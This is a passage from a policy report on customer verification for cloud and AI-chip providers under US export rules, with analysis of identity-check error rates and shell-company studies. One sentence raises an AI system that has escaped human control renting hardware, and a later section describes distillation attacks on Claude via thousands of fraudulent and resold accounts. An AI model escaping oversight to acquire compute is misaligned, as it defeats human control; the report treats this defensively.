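Senior management would have to approve the program. In deciding whether to grant an exemption, Commerce would also consider whether the provider helped with police investigations and belonged to a consortium in which providers share what they learn about attackers.

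The Institute for Security and Technology wanted abuse deterrence to be the normal route and the identity program the fallback. It sought three changes, because it thought providers would otherwise choose the identity program as the safer option. It asked Commerce to pause the one-year compliance period while a provider was setting up a deterrence program in good faith, to state the minimum such a program must contain, and to give a provider a fair chance to fix any faults before withdrawing its exemption. Without that chance, a provider that lost its exemption would immediately be in breach for having no identity program.

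In 2025, after a year of discussions with providers and other experts, the institute published Kelly and Saade's *Deterring the Abuse of U.S. IaaS Products*, which sets out a design for the consortium. Kelly and Saade suggest federated learning, in which each provider trains a shared detection model on its own data and passes on only the changes to the model, so customers' records stay with the provider.

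Abuse deterrence is better suited to use against hacking than an identity check is. An attack leaves traces in the provider's systems no matter who the attacker claims to be, and monitoring can also catch an attacker who has stolen an honest customer's account. But abuse deterrence acts only after suspicious activity has begun, and it gives investigators less information because the provider may never have established who the customer was.

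It is much less suitable for controlling access to AI chips. If Larkfield trains a model, its activity looks the same whether its parent company is in Dublin or Shenzhen, so the provider has no warning sign to detect. Commerce seems to have recognised this, since the exemption did not cover the duty to report foreign customers who train large models. An exempt provider would still have had to work out which of its largest customers were foreign and give Commerce their names and addresses.

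### Checking only the largest customers

In 2023, a few months before Commerce published its rule, Egan and Heim proposed that providers investigate only customers whose total use of computing power passed a high threshold. Providers would keep records on these customers, look for fraud, and report those that matched risk profiles set by the government.

To apply the threshold, a provider can estimate a customer's total from its bill:

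operations = chips × seconds rented × operations per second per chip × share of that speed actually used

Suppose each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second and customers typically achieve 40% of that. Larkfield's 4,000 chips, running for 90 days, would perform about 1.2 × 10^25 operations. If the threshold were 10^25, a figure invented for this example, the provider would have to check Larkfield. The provider may not know what percentage Larkfield achieves, but it can cautiously assume 100%, which gives 3.1 × 10^25 operations.

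The main advantage is that the provider no longer has to sort foreign customers from American ones to decide whom to check. It decides by the size of a customer's bill, which customers can't change by lying about where they live. The threshold can also apply to Americans, which Egan and Heim want because they are also concerned about the safety of models developed in the United States. They suggest that large technology companies might have to keep similar records of their own internal use.

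A threshold also makes careful checks affordable. Suppose a provider spends $4,500 on each customer above it, the most that banks reported. That pays for enough time to follow a chain of ownership through several countries. For 300 customers, the total is $1.35 million, about a third of what it would cost to give 100,000 customers Commerce's 20-minute check.

The government would learn early which companies were developing the most advanced models, and could check whether AI companies were keeping their voluntary safety commitments. Egan and Heim add that requiring every large customer to be a legitimate legal entity could stop an AI system that had escaped human control from renting hardware.

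The scheme does almost nothing about the problem in the 2021 order, because a hacker with one rented server would never come near the threshold. The scheme would also miss specialised models that are dangerous but need little computing power to train. Egan and Heim left out computing power used to run finished models. If the rules covered only training, and the provider could tell training from running, a customer could rent thousands of chips to run a downloaded model without counting towards the threshold.

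A more basic difficulty is that customers can split their orders, as in the earlier example of the businesswoman with four companies. If Larkfield divided its 4,000 chips equally among four apparently unrelated companies, each could perform only 7.8 × 10^24 operations at full speed, which is below the threshold. A workable scheme would therefore need a lower threshold for collecting ownership details and a higher one for the full investigation. The lower threshold would bring back some of the cost that the scheme was meant to avoid.

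The threshold would also have to fall as training becomes more efficient, so more customers would be checked, many of them harmless. Egan and Heim recommend that the government review the threshold periodically with the industry, and that the Commerce Department build the expertise to do so. They also want other countries to adopt similar rules, since customers could otherwise avoid the threshold by renting elsewhere.

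### What became of the proposal

Akin's lawyers expected Commerce to issue a final rule, but it appears to have neither issued one nor formally withdrawn the proposal. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025.

The draft duties to report large training runs and to make foreign resellers verify their customers both relied on Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025.

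The older order, Executive Order 13984 of 2021, remains in effect. In March 2026, the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026) extended by another year the national emergency on which the order depends. The notice marks Executive Order 14110 as revoked but has no such note for the 2021 order. Commerce therefore still has the basis for a rule on verifying foreign customers, although the order only required it to "propose" regulations, which it did in 2024.

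US cloud providers therefore still have no general duty under either order to verify their foreign customers. When Commerce returned to the subject in November 2026, it used export law instead. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) targets overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in certain countries.

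## What must data centre operators find out under the US rule of November 2026?

The November rule narrows a gap that the Commerce Department had left in US export controls. In January 2009, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised that supplying computing capacity through a grid or cloud was not subject to US export regulations. It reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Export law dealt with chips, software and technical data that crossed a border, but a foreign customer who ran a program on somebody else's chips received only the results.

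The gap became important after October 2022, when the United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China. Suppliers came to need a licence to ship these chips to companies headquartered in China or to their subsidiaries elsewhere, but those companies could still rent the chips abroad.

The new rule restricts the supply of chips to data centres that rent computing power to certain customers, so operators need to know who their customers are and who owns them. It doesn't declare that renting out a chip is an export, and Wiley's lawyers conclude that it narrows the 2009 position without entirely overturning it.

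### When a supplier needs a licence

Under the rule, a company needs a licence to export advanced AI chips, re-export them or transfer them within a foreign country if it has "knowledge" that they will go into a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing power (defined below) to certain customers. These customers, called "covered customers" in this section, are companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, and companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. The embargo list covers more than 20 countries, including China, Iran and North Korea, and counts Hong Kong as part of China.

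The duty falls first on whoever ships the chips, but it can pass to the data centre. If an operator starts serving covered customers after the chips arrive, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires the owner, the operator or another party making the transfer to get a licence. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even to someone who had no part in the original sale. The rule also covers chips built into foreign-made servers, because the exemption that export law often gives foreign products with a small share of US content isn't available here.

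Needing a licence is not the same as a ban, and officials will review applications case by case.

The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt from this requirement if the supplier files reports. Stan (2026) writes in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the reports are monthly. A buyer in Singapore therefore has a reason to prove where its parent is, while a covered customer has a reason to hide it.

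### Converting the threshold into chips

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). The unit dates from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised the original chip restrictions. To find a chip's TPP, multiply the trillions of operations it can perform per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on:

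TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so the regulations use whichever length gives the highest TPP. The standard data-centre version of Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. The threshold is therefore about 760 of these chips (12,000,000 ÷ 15,800).

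| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to reach 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100, plug-in card | about 12,100 | about 990 |
| Nvidia H100, standard data-centre version | about 15,800 | about 760 |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | about 330 |

If Larkfield's 4,000 chips were standard H100s, they would come to about 63 million TPP, over five times the threshold.

TPP measures speed, so the threshold limits how much capacity a customer can use at once, not the total over time. A covered customer could rent 750 H100s for a year without reaching the threshold. At 40% of full speed, those chips would perform about 9.4 × 10^24 operations, roughly three-quarters of what Larkfield's order in the earlier example would perform in 90 days. Egan and Heim propose a threshold based on total operations, which would treat the two customers almost alike.

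The rule is also broader than their proposal, because it is meant to restrict running advanced models as well as training them.

### Does the threshold apply to each customer or to all of them?

Suppose three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 300 H100s at the same data centre. Each uses about 4.7 million TPP, well below the threshold, but together they use about 14.2 million. Whether the data centre needs a licence depends on whether it has to add the three amounts together.

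The rule can be read as counting computing power separately for each customer or together for all covered customers. In explaining the new control, the Bureau of Industry and Security refers to access for "an entity" headquartered in one of the listed places, which suggests a separate count for each customer. Its summary, however, refers to data centres that supply "companies" there. Morrison Foerster also uses the plural, and describes the threshold as an aggregate at one data centre or across linked ones. The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves covered customers from the rest, advice that makes most sense if those customers count together. It also names aggregation as a key issue for the industry to raise in comments.

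An operator that wants to be safe should add up all its covered customers. This also simplifies the check in one respect, because the operator only has to establish where each company and its ultimate parent are headquartered. If the limit applied to each customer separately, the operator would need a duplicate search to find out whether the three companies had the same owner. Under a limit on the total, the businesswoman with four companies would gain nothing by splitting her order within one data centre, unless she could hide the location of a parent.

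The disadvantage is that small customers count too. An operator can limit the work by assuming that every customer it hasn't checked is covered. Suppose known covered customers use 200 H100s and unchecked customers use another 400. The total would be 600, below the threshold of 760. The operator could then concentrate on its largest customers and trace the smaller ones only if the total approached the threshold.

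Customers can still split their orders between data centres. The rule counts "linked data centres" together, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two buildings that work as one cloud region would probably qualify. But if a covered customer rents 700 H100s from each of four unconnected operators, it has 2,800 chips and no operator sees more than 700. Training one large model across the four sites would be slow and difficult, and connecting them might make them "linked", but running many copies of a finished model across them would be much easier.

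### What counts as knowledge?

In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that something is true. Officials can infer such awareness when a company deliberately avoids the facts, so an operator can't protect itself by not asking who owns its customers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule also places a duty of "robust due diligence" on data centres, foreign chip factories and chip exporters. They have to look into whether anyone in the listed places owns a stake in a customer or controls it, even through other companies. This duty is broader than the test for whether a licence is needed. If a fund in Shanghai owns 10% of a customer whose headquarters and ultimate parent are both in Dublin, the operator should find out about the fund, but the stake does not by itself make the customer a covered one.

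The standard also differs from the banks' "reasonable belief", which a bank can't meet without finding out who its customer is. The export rule depends on what the supplier knew, or had reason to know, about where the chips' computing power would go. A supplier that can't establish who owns a customer could therefore fail the banks' standard without breaking the export rule. But BIS has long told exporters to resolve warning signs before they ship, and a large customer's refusal to name its parent company is an obvious one.

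Every party in the supply chain depends on what the next one tells it. A chip maker may sell to a server manufacturer, which sells to a data centre operator, which rents capacity to a reseller. The chip maker needs a licence if it knows that the data centre will serve covered customers, but it has probably never dealt with those customers.

The rule covers "direct or indirect access" and computing power supplied "to or for" a covered company, so operators have to ask resellers about their customers. An operator may also have to consider whether a customer in Dublin is training a model for a client in Beijing, which checking the customer's ownership would not reveal.

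### Tracing a company's owners

The licence test is an attribute check, but the relevant headquarters may belong to a company several steps removed from the one placing the order.

Suppose that Tern Analytics, an invented company in Singapore, asks a data centre in Norway for 1,000 H100s. The order comes to about 15.8 million TPP, so it would exceed the threshold by itself. Tern truthfully says that its headquarters are in Singapore. The operator then works upward:

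1. Singapore's companies register shows that a holding company in the Cayman Islands owns 70% of Tern. Its two founders own 15% each.
2. The Cayman register doesn't publish shareholders, so the operator asks Tern for a certified copy of the holding company's share register. It shows that a firm in Hangzhou owns 60% and a Singapore investment fund owns 40%.
3. Chinese company records show that the Hangzhou firm has many small shareholders and no parent company. Its annual report confirms that its management works in Hangzhou.

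If control follows the majority of shares at each step, the Hangzhou firm controls the holding company, which controls Tern. Tern's ultimate parent is therefore in China, and supplying the chips for its order requires a licence.

The Hangzhou firm controls 70% of the votes in Tern, because it controls the holding company and can use all of that company's votes. Multiplying the two shareholdings would miss this control, since it gives the firm only 42% of Tern (0.6 × 0.7). A bank-style search for individuals who own more than 25% would also miss it. The search would find nobody, because the founders have 15% each and the Hangzhou firm's shareholders have stakes that are too small.

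The operator also can't rely on where a company is registered to tell where its headquarters are. Alibaba's listed parent company, for example, is registered in the Cayman Islands, but the group's headquarters are in Hangzhou. A register entry usually gives a legal address, which may belong to a law firm or an agent. Better evidence includes annual reports, tax records and where the senior managers work.

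If the operator finds a Chinese company among a customer's owners, it must still trace ownership to the ultimate parent. The licence test depends on where the customer has its own headquarters and where its ultimate parent is, but not on the companies between them. If a US company owned the Hangzhou firm outright, Tern's ultimate parent would be in the United States and Tern would not meet the test. A US carmaker's subsidiary would meet it if the subsidiary had its own headquarters in Shanghai.

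| Customer's headquarters | Company in between | Ultimate parent's headquarters | Covered customer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Cayman Islands | Hangzhou | Yes |
| Singapore | Hangzhou | United States | No |
| Shanghai | None | United States | Yes |
| Singapore | None | None, but the founders live in Shenzhen | Apparently not, but due diligence should find the founders |

The last row shows a limit of a test based on companies. Two founders in Shenzhen can own a Singapore company directly, so that it has no parent company. If the company really is run from Singapore, it appears to fall outside the licence requirement, although the founders may have as much control as a parent company would. An operator should at least ask whether the company's real headquarters is in Singapore.

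The weakest evidence in Tern's chain is the share register in step 2, because Tern supplied it. A dishonest customer could forge the register or list a "nominee", somebody who holds shares on another's behalf. The next section covers the evidence on hidden owners. The chance of error also grows with each step. If an operator has a 95% chance of getting each of three steps right, and its mistakes are independent, it gets the whole chain right about 86% of the time.

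Ownership can also change after the check. If an operator cleared Tern in January and the Hangzhou firm bought the holding company in March, the operator would then be serving a covered customer. Because the rule applies to later changes in use, the operator should require customers to report ownership changes and should recheck the registers from time to time.

### Recommender systems and existing customers

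The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as software that chooses products for an online shopper or posts for a social media user. The Bureau of Industry and Security says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. A large Chinese retailer could therefore rent thousands of chips for its recommendations, and neither the supplier nor the operator would need a licence.

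Here the check concerns what the customer does with the chips. The operator can't learn this by tracing Tern's ownership, and the same hardware can run a recommender system one week and train a language model the next. The operator could put the permitted use in the contract and watch for signs of other uses. Heim and colleagues argue that providers can probably detect large training runs without reading a customer's code. That would help, but a recommender system is also an AI model that needs training, so the operator would have to distinguish one kind of training from another.

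Data centres that were already providing significant computing power to covered customers have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions", which could prevent them from buying more chips. Within the 90 days, operators therefore have to trace their customers' owners, whom they may never have asked about, and wait for a decision on the licence.

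BIS is accepting public comments until 19 January 2027. Ordinarily, an agency publishes a proposal and considers comments before a rule takes effect. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, explains that Commerce could skip much of that process by issuing an "interim final" rule under a 2018 export-control law. The deadline for existing services comes only four weeks after the comment period ends, so BIS has little time to fix problems such as the unclear threshold before operators have to comply.

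### Arguments over the rule

BIS's main argument for the rule is that it brings the treatment of remote access closer to the existing controls on physical shipments. This is persuasive up to a point. If the aim is to keep a Chinese developer from training on advanced US chips, it makes little sense to stop the developer from buying 4,000 of them for its own building in Malaysia while letting it rent 4,000 in the building next door.

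The same argument counts against the rule's treatment of data centres in the United States. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* that both the Trump and Biden administrations have let Chinese companies use Nvidia hardware on American soil. The November rule does not prevent this because it controls exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, but not deliveries from a US supplier to a data centre in Virginia. The rule therefore requires an operator in Norway, but not one in Virginia, to trace Tern's owners. The 2024 proposal would instead have made US providers check their foreign customers.

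No general rule requires the operator of a data centre in Virginia to find out who owns its customers. US authorities can more easily investigate that data centre than one abroad and order it to cut off a customer. That could justify the difference, but they would first need to know that the customer was there.

AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since BIS issued the rule. SemiAnalysis also reported that Nvidia had told partners to halt server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and that banks had put related loans on hold. These effects can't be attributed to customer checks alone, since the new licence requirement for five countries took effect on the same day. Some of the delayed business may go ahead once suppliers have licences.

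SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese AI companies may respond by training their models in China and running them overseas. That would fit the way the threshold works, because running a model is easier to divide among small, unconnected data centres than training one. The firm also estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have already reached China, and checks on overseas cloud customers don't affect those chips.

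The law firm Morrison Foerster says the rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies remotely. The dispute matters to operators that relied on the advice of 2009 and 2014.

BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, but BIS will have to interpret it and decide on the licences. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, told Stan that they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS didn't write. This unusual authorship doesn't show that the rule is badly designed.

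### The Remote Access Security Act

A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would address the gap more directly. It would amend the 2018 export-control law to let Commerce regulate remote access to controlled technology, as well as exports and transfers of the technology itself. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate.

The November rule relies on the existing law, so it has to work through the supply of chips. Under the bill, Commerce could regulate the rental itself, potentially including rentals from data centres in the United States. It could also better rebut the argument that using a chip over the internet is not an export. The bill would not make the customer check easier, because an operator would still have to establish which company was using the chips and who owned it.

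### Customer checks in China and the European Union

US export rules also require some customer checks inside China. In January 2026, BIS began reviewing licence applications case by case for the sale to China of certain chips with a TPP below 21,000, including Nvidia's H200, as Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* describes. The licence conditions in the Federal Register (2026) require the company that receives the chips to use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access. A Chinese data centre may therefore have to screen its customers to meet US requirements.

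Chinese law focuses more on who the user is than on where the user's ultimate parent is located. China's cybersecurity law requires companies to obtain users' real identities before providing services such as internet access and domain registration. Alibaba Cloud requires customers to complete real-name registration before they buy servers in mainland China. This helps the authorities trace online activity to a person or company.

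The European Union does not appear to have a general rule that cloud providers must verify customers' identities or trace their owners. Its 2022 cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires verified registration data for internet domain names, but not for rented servers. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on the developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, not on the companies that rent out the chips. A data centre in Frankfurt that rents Nvidia chips to Tern would have to trace Tern's owners mainly because of US export law.

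## How often do the checks admit impostors and turn away honest customers?

The operator traces Tern's owners through passports, register entries and share registers, any of which could be false. Identity checks also reject some honest people whose papers are in order. The best evidence on checks of people comes from US government tests, and the best evidence on checks of companies comes from researchers who posed as customers and tried to buy anonymous companies.

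### Checking documents and faces

In 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security ran the Remote Identity Validation Rally, which tested software that checks people's identities through their phones. Three steps were tested separately: whether an identity document is genuine, whether a selfie matches the photograph on it, and whether a live person, rather than a printout or a screen, is in front of the camera (liveness detection). The department published the results under code names, but some vendors have revealed which results are theirs.

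The document checks did worst. The department tested seven systems on genuine identity documents from Maryland and California and on fakes from its investigators' laboratory. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reported that only two systems met the minimum standard for catching fakes and only three met the one for accepting genuine documents. One system met both. Another accepted over 10% of the fakes but less than 3% of the genuine documents.

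In an earlier round, the department tested 12 document systems on 1,000 genuine cards and 1,000 fakes. It never published the detailed results, but Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* explains that accuracy depended on which state had issued the card and which phone took the picture. The department recommended systems with error rates below 10%, which is also NIST's limit. That limit is lenient, because if a fraud ring could submit unrelated fakes to a system that accepts 10% of them, it would have a better than even chance of getting one accepted by the seventh attempt. Providers therefore have a good reason to follow NIST's advice and search records of earlier fraud.

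Selfie matching worked much better. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* describes a test of 16 vendors' systems with 1,632 volunteers. Ten systems met the department's minimum standards and five met its stricter goals, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. Three systems failed to match more than half of the genuine users. A researcher at the test facility thought these vendors might have configured their software badly or had trouble processing the images.

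On the median system, impostors from the same demographic groups as the cardholder produced false matches 11 times as often as impostors in general, and only seven of the 16 systems kept this rate acceptably low. The vendor Shufti, one of the five that met all the goals, reported 50 false matches in 250,000 such comparisons, or 1 in 5,000. The rate for impostors from the same demographic groups is more relevant to a provider worried about fraud, because a thief with several stolen documents will use the one with the most similar face.

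Active liveness detection systems ask the user to do something on camera, while passive ones only analyse the images. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reported that three of six active systems met the minimum standard for catching attacks, but only one of 12 passive systems did.

| Step and system | Fakes or impostors accepted | Genuine documents or users rejected |
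|---|---|---|
| Document check, system 5 | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| Document check, system 4 | over 10% | over 97% |
| Selfie match, Paravision | under 0.01% | under 0.08% |
| Liveness, Paravision (passive) | 1.7% | under 0.5% |
| Liveness, Idemia (active) | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| Liveness, active system 2 | 0% | about 6% |

Multiplying the acceptance rates in the table would understate how many impostors get through all three steps, because the steps catch different kinds of fraud. Someone who puts their own photograph on a forged card will pass the selfie match and the liveness check with their own face, so only the document check can stop them. Someone with a stolen card will pass the document check, so the other two have to catch them. A provider's protection against forged cards therefore depends on its document check, however accurate its face matching is.

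AI tools can now produce convincing images of documents and faces, but Biometric Update's reports on the tests give no separate error rates for such images. Biometric Update also mentions a 2025 academic competition which found that fake identity cards remain hard to detect. If the department's fakes were easier to spot than those fraudsters now make, the rates in the table are too optimistic.

### Honest people who fail

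Homeland Security tested each step separately in a laboratory. The General Services Administration (GSA), which provides shared services to US federal agencies, tested the whole process with people using their own phones wherever they were. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) analyses the results for 3,991 people. Each person photographed an identity card and took a selfie for each of five vendors' products. The researchers counted every rejection of a genuine person as an error, whichever step caused it.

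Of the five products, the best wrongly rejected 10.5% of people, three rejected between 14.3% and 15.8%, and the other rejected 53.1%. The true rates may be higher, because the results leave out people who gave up before trying all five.

Fatima and colleagues also compared error rates across demographic groups. A small group's error rate can differ from the average by chance, so they redrew the sample 1,000 times to see how large such differences usually are, and set a margin for each product. One product had an overall error rate of 15.8% and a margin of 5.5 percentage points. Its error rates for Black participants and for people with the darkest skin tones exceeded the resulting upper limit of 21.3%. Another product had an unusually low rejection rate for Asian American and Pacific Islander participants. The best product's error rates stayed within its margin for every group.

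Staying within the margin doesn't prove that a product treats groups equally. The best product's margin ran from 6% to 15%, so it could have rejected one group 14% of the time, a third more often than average, and still passed. NIST limits differences between groups to 25%, but that limit applies only to the biometric comparison.

As with failed logins, most of the people who fail may be honest. Suppose that 1,000 people apply, 10 of them are impostors, and the provider uses a product that rejects 10.5% of honest people and 90% of impostors. It will reject 104 honest people and 9 impostors, so about 92% of the people it rejects will be honest. (The 90% is an assumption, because Fatima and colleagues did not measure how much fraud the products caught. A product that rejects few honest people might simply be lenient.)

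At an error rate of 10.5%, a provider with 300 large customers would need an employee to check about 32 of them another way, for example by meeting them. A provider with 100,000 customers would have 10,500 to check, and many of them would probably go elsewhere. Fatima and colleagues suggest comparing the card with the issuer's own records where the issuer offers this. That could reduce both kinds of error, because a forged card usually has no matching record, while a genuine card has one even if it was photographed badly.

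### Buying an anonymous company

A company's papers can be genuine without showing who controls it. Corporate service providers will set up a company in days or even hours, sometimes for a few hundred dollars. FATF's rules require authorities to be able to trace a company to its beneficial owners, but in practice this usually depends on whether the provider asked the buyer for identification.

In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether agents who set up companies ask customers for proof of identity. In 2010 and 2011, they posed as 21 invented consultants and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 agents in 182 countries. Each email asked for help setting up a company, said the consultant wanted confidentiality, and asked which identity documents the agent would need. The researchers randomly varied the details to make some consultants look harmless and others show obvious signs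 of corruption or of financing terrorism. They counted an agent as complying with the rules if it asked for a certified copy of a government photo ID.

Of the agents who replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification and 22% asked for none at all. Findley and colleagues also worked out how many agents a buyer would have to approach, on average, to get one offer of an anonymous company:

approaches needed = 1 ÷ share of approaches that produce such an offer

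The answer was about 25 in tax havens, 12 in other developing countries and 8 in rich countries. In a separate US sample it was 11, but only because most US agents never replied to any enquiry, even a harmless follow-up. Of the US agents who did reply, 41.5% asked for no identification. Only 10 of 1,722 US agents asked for a certified copy.

Obvious warning signs made surprisingly little difference. Outside the United States, a consultant who looked harmless needed 11.5 approaches on average, and one who looked corrupt needed 11.3. A consultant who might be financing terrorism needed 18.5, but could still send that many emails in an afternoon.

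The results also contradict the usual assumptions about which countries to distrust. No agent in the Cayman Islands offered an anonymous company, while Ireland was among the easiest places to get one. A provider that accepted Larkfield's Irish papers without question but worried about Tern's Cayman holding company would have been more suspicious of the wrong country, at least in 2011.

Some agents who made an offer by email may have asked for documents before completing the sale. The researchers reduced this problem by asking again whenever a reply didn't mention identification. The age of the data is a more serious concern because many countries have tightened their rules since 2011, but the team repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 approaches. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports that the share of approaches producing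 an offer without identification rose from 8.7% to 10%, while the share producing a request for certified documents fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The two rounds used different pools of agents, so the checks may not have really become weaker, but there is little sign of improvement.

The main reform between the two rounds was the spread of public registers of beneficial owners. Findley and colleagues point out that owners had to declare themselves on these registers but did not have to provide proof. The British register, for example, listed a Mr Jesus Christ as resident in "Heaven".

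### What a bank account proves

A provider may be relying on a weak check if it assumes that a company's bank has already vetted the company. For *Banking bad?* (2024), Findley, Nielson and Sharman set up real shell companies and asked banks around the world for accounts. Some of the companies showed signs of corruption, terrorist financing or tax evasion, and others looked innocuous. The banks barely distinguished between them when deciding whether to offer an account or how carefully to ask about owners.

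ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) reports that the experiment used 12 companies to contact 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediaries. Banks replied less often to companies that showed signs of terrorist financing, and refused them more often. But about a third of the replies that asked for further documents did not say that the documents had to identify the beneficial owner, so any representative's papers would have met the request.

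The researchers claimed annual revenues of $500,000, $3 million or $30 million, and banks showed no clear preference for the richer companies either. This counts against the explanation that banks ignore risk out of greed. Findley and colleagues think banks may just be following routines.

These results mean that a cloud provider can treat a register entry and a bank account as good evidence that Larkfield exists, but as much weaker evidence of who owns it. The provider should ask for the owners' identity documents, since the head of engineering's passport reveals nothing about them. It should also ask who checked the ownership details and against what. A Cayman agent may hold a certified copy of the owner's passport, and the customer could authorise the agent to release it. An agent in Delaware may have nothing to release, as one agent told the researchers that it takes no information and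 so has none to give.

### Three ways to admit the wrong customer

Better documents and better face matching would prevent only some of the failures that matter to a provider.

A customer with a false identity is not who it claims to be. It might have a forged passport or papers stolen from a real company.

With a **front**, the customer is who it claims to be, but somebody else uses the access. If Larkfield were an independent Irish company that rented 4,000 chips and passed the logins to a firm in Shenzhen, every document it gave the provider would be genuine. A nominee shareholder is also a front, and so is a reseller that hides its customers.

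**Later misuse** occurs when a genuine customer uses the access itself, but for something harmful. It may have planned this from the start or decided on it later.

Matching software tests whether the evidence belongs to the party claimed. With a front or later misuse, it does belong to that party, so the correct result is a match and a perfect system would let the customer in. Suppose that 100 harmful customers apply, of whom 50 use false identities, 30 use fronts and 20 will misuse access under their own names. If the provider catches a share d of the false identities, the number it admits is

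50 × (1 − d) + 30 + 20.

With d at 90%, it admits 55. If it improves its matching so that only 1 false identity in 100 gets through instead of 10, it still admits 50 or 51. The actual improvement would probably be even smaller, because some of the people who could no longer use a false identity would find a front.

| Failure | Is the claimed identity true? | Would better matching help? | What else could reveal it |
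|---|---|---|---|
| False identity | No | Yes | Confirmation from whoever issued the document |
| Front | Yes | Rarely | Payment records, links between accounts, signs that others use the access |
| Later misuse | Yes | No | Monitoring of what the customer does |

Matching can occasionally help detect fronts. If someone opens an account and sells it, a provider that asks for a new selfie every month will notice that the original holder has gone, unless the buyer pays the holder to keep taking selfies.

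### Restricted models reached through other accounts

AI developers have published more about indirect access than cloud providers have. Anthropic does not offer its Claude models in China, but its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reports that three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Their purpose was distillation, or training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely distil their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid competitors from distilling Claude.

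The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could plausibly reach, so even a careful check of any one account might have found nothing odd. To attribute the accounts to three companies, Anthropic had to connect them with each other, which is in effect a one-to-many search. It could finish that search only after the accounts had been used a good deal.

A larger case followed within months. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reported that Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or roughly 850 each. Accounts that busy are easier to spot, but the total was still more than nine times the February figure.

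Anthropic made both attributions itself, and it competes with the companies it names. The accounts it calls "fraudulent" may include some opened under invented identities and others opened in the names of real people who lent or sold them, and the published totals don't separate the two. Stricter identity proofing would have stopped many of the accounts with invented identities but few of those in real people's names.

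Resellers are a clearer example of fronts. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes an office building in Beijing where about six tenants sell access to Claude and ChatGPT. Such resellers advertise openly, take payment in yuan, and forward each customer's requests through accounts registered abroad. The developer sees the foreign account but cannot directly see the person in China who typed the request. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) covers the servers that forward these requests. Its summary gives a count of over 10,800 rather than the headline's 80,000, but even the lower number suggests an established trade.

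Misuse by the account's own user is also well documented. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The users included criminals, sellers of commercial spyware and state propaganda institutions. A spyware company can have a valid registration, real directors and a legitimate bank account, so it could pass every check in this section. Anthropic presents these operations as its most notable cases rather than typical ones, so they can't show how common such customers are.

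Chinese companies could generally rent restricted chips abroad openly until November 2026, so much indirect access to chips has required no deception. SemiAnalysis's estimate of the restricted chips that have reached China doesn't separate those bought through front companies from those bought from sellers who never asked who the buyer was.

Renting chips through a front is harder to conceal than renting a model. A reseller can divide millions of short requests among thousands of cheap accounts, but a customer that wants to train a large model needs thousands of chips working together, usually under one contract, so the provider has a single large customer to investigate. Fronts that only run finished models don't need that many chips working together, so they will look more like the fronts that Anthropic found.

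### Do imperfect checks still help?

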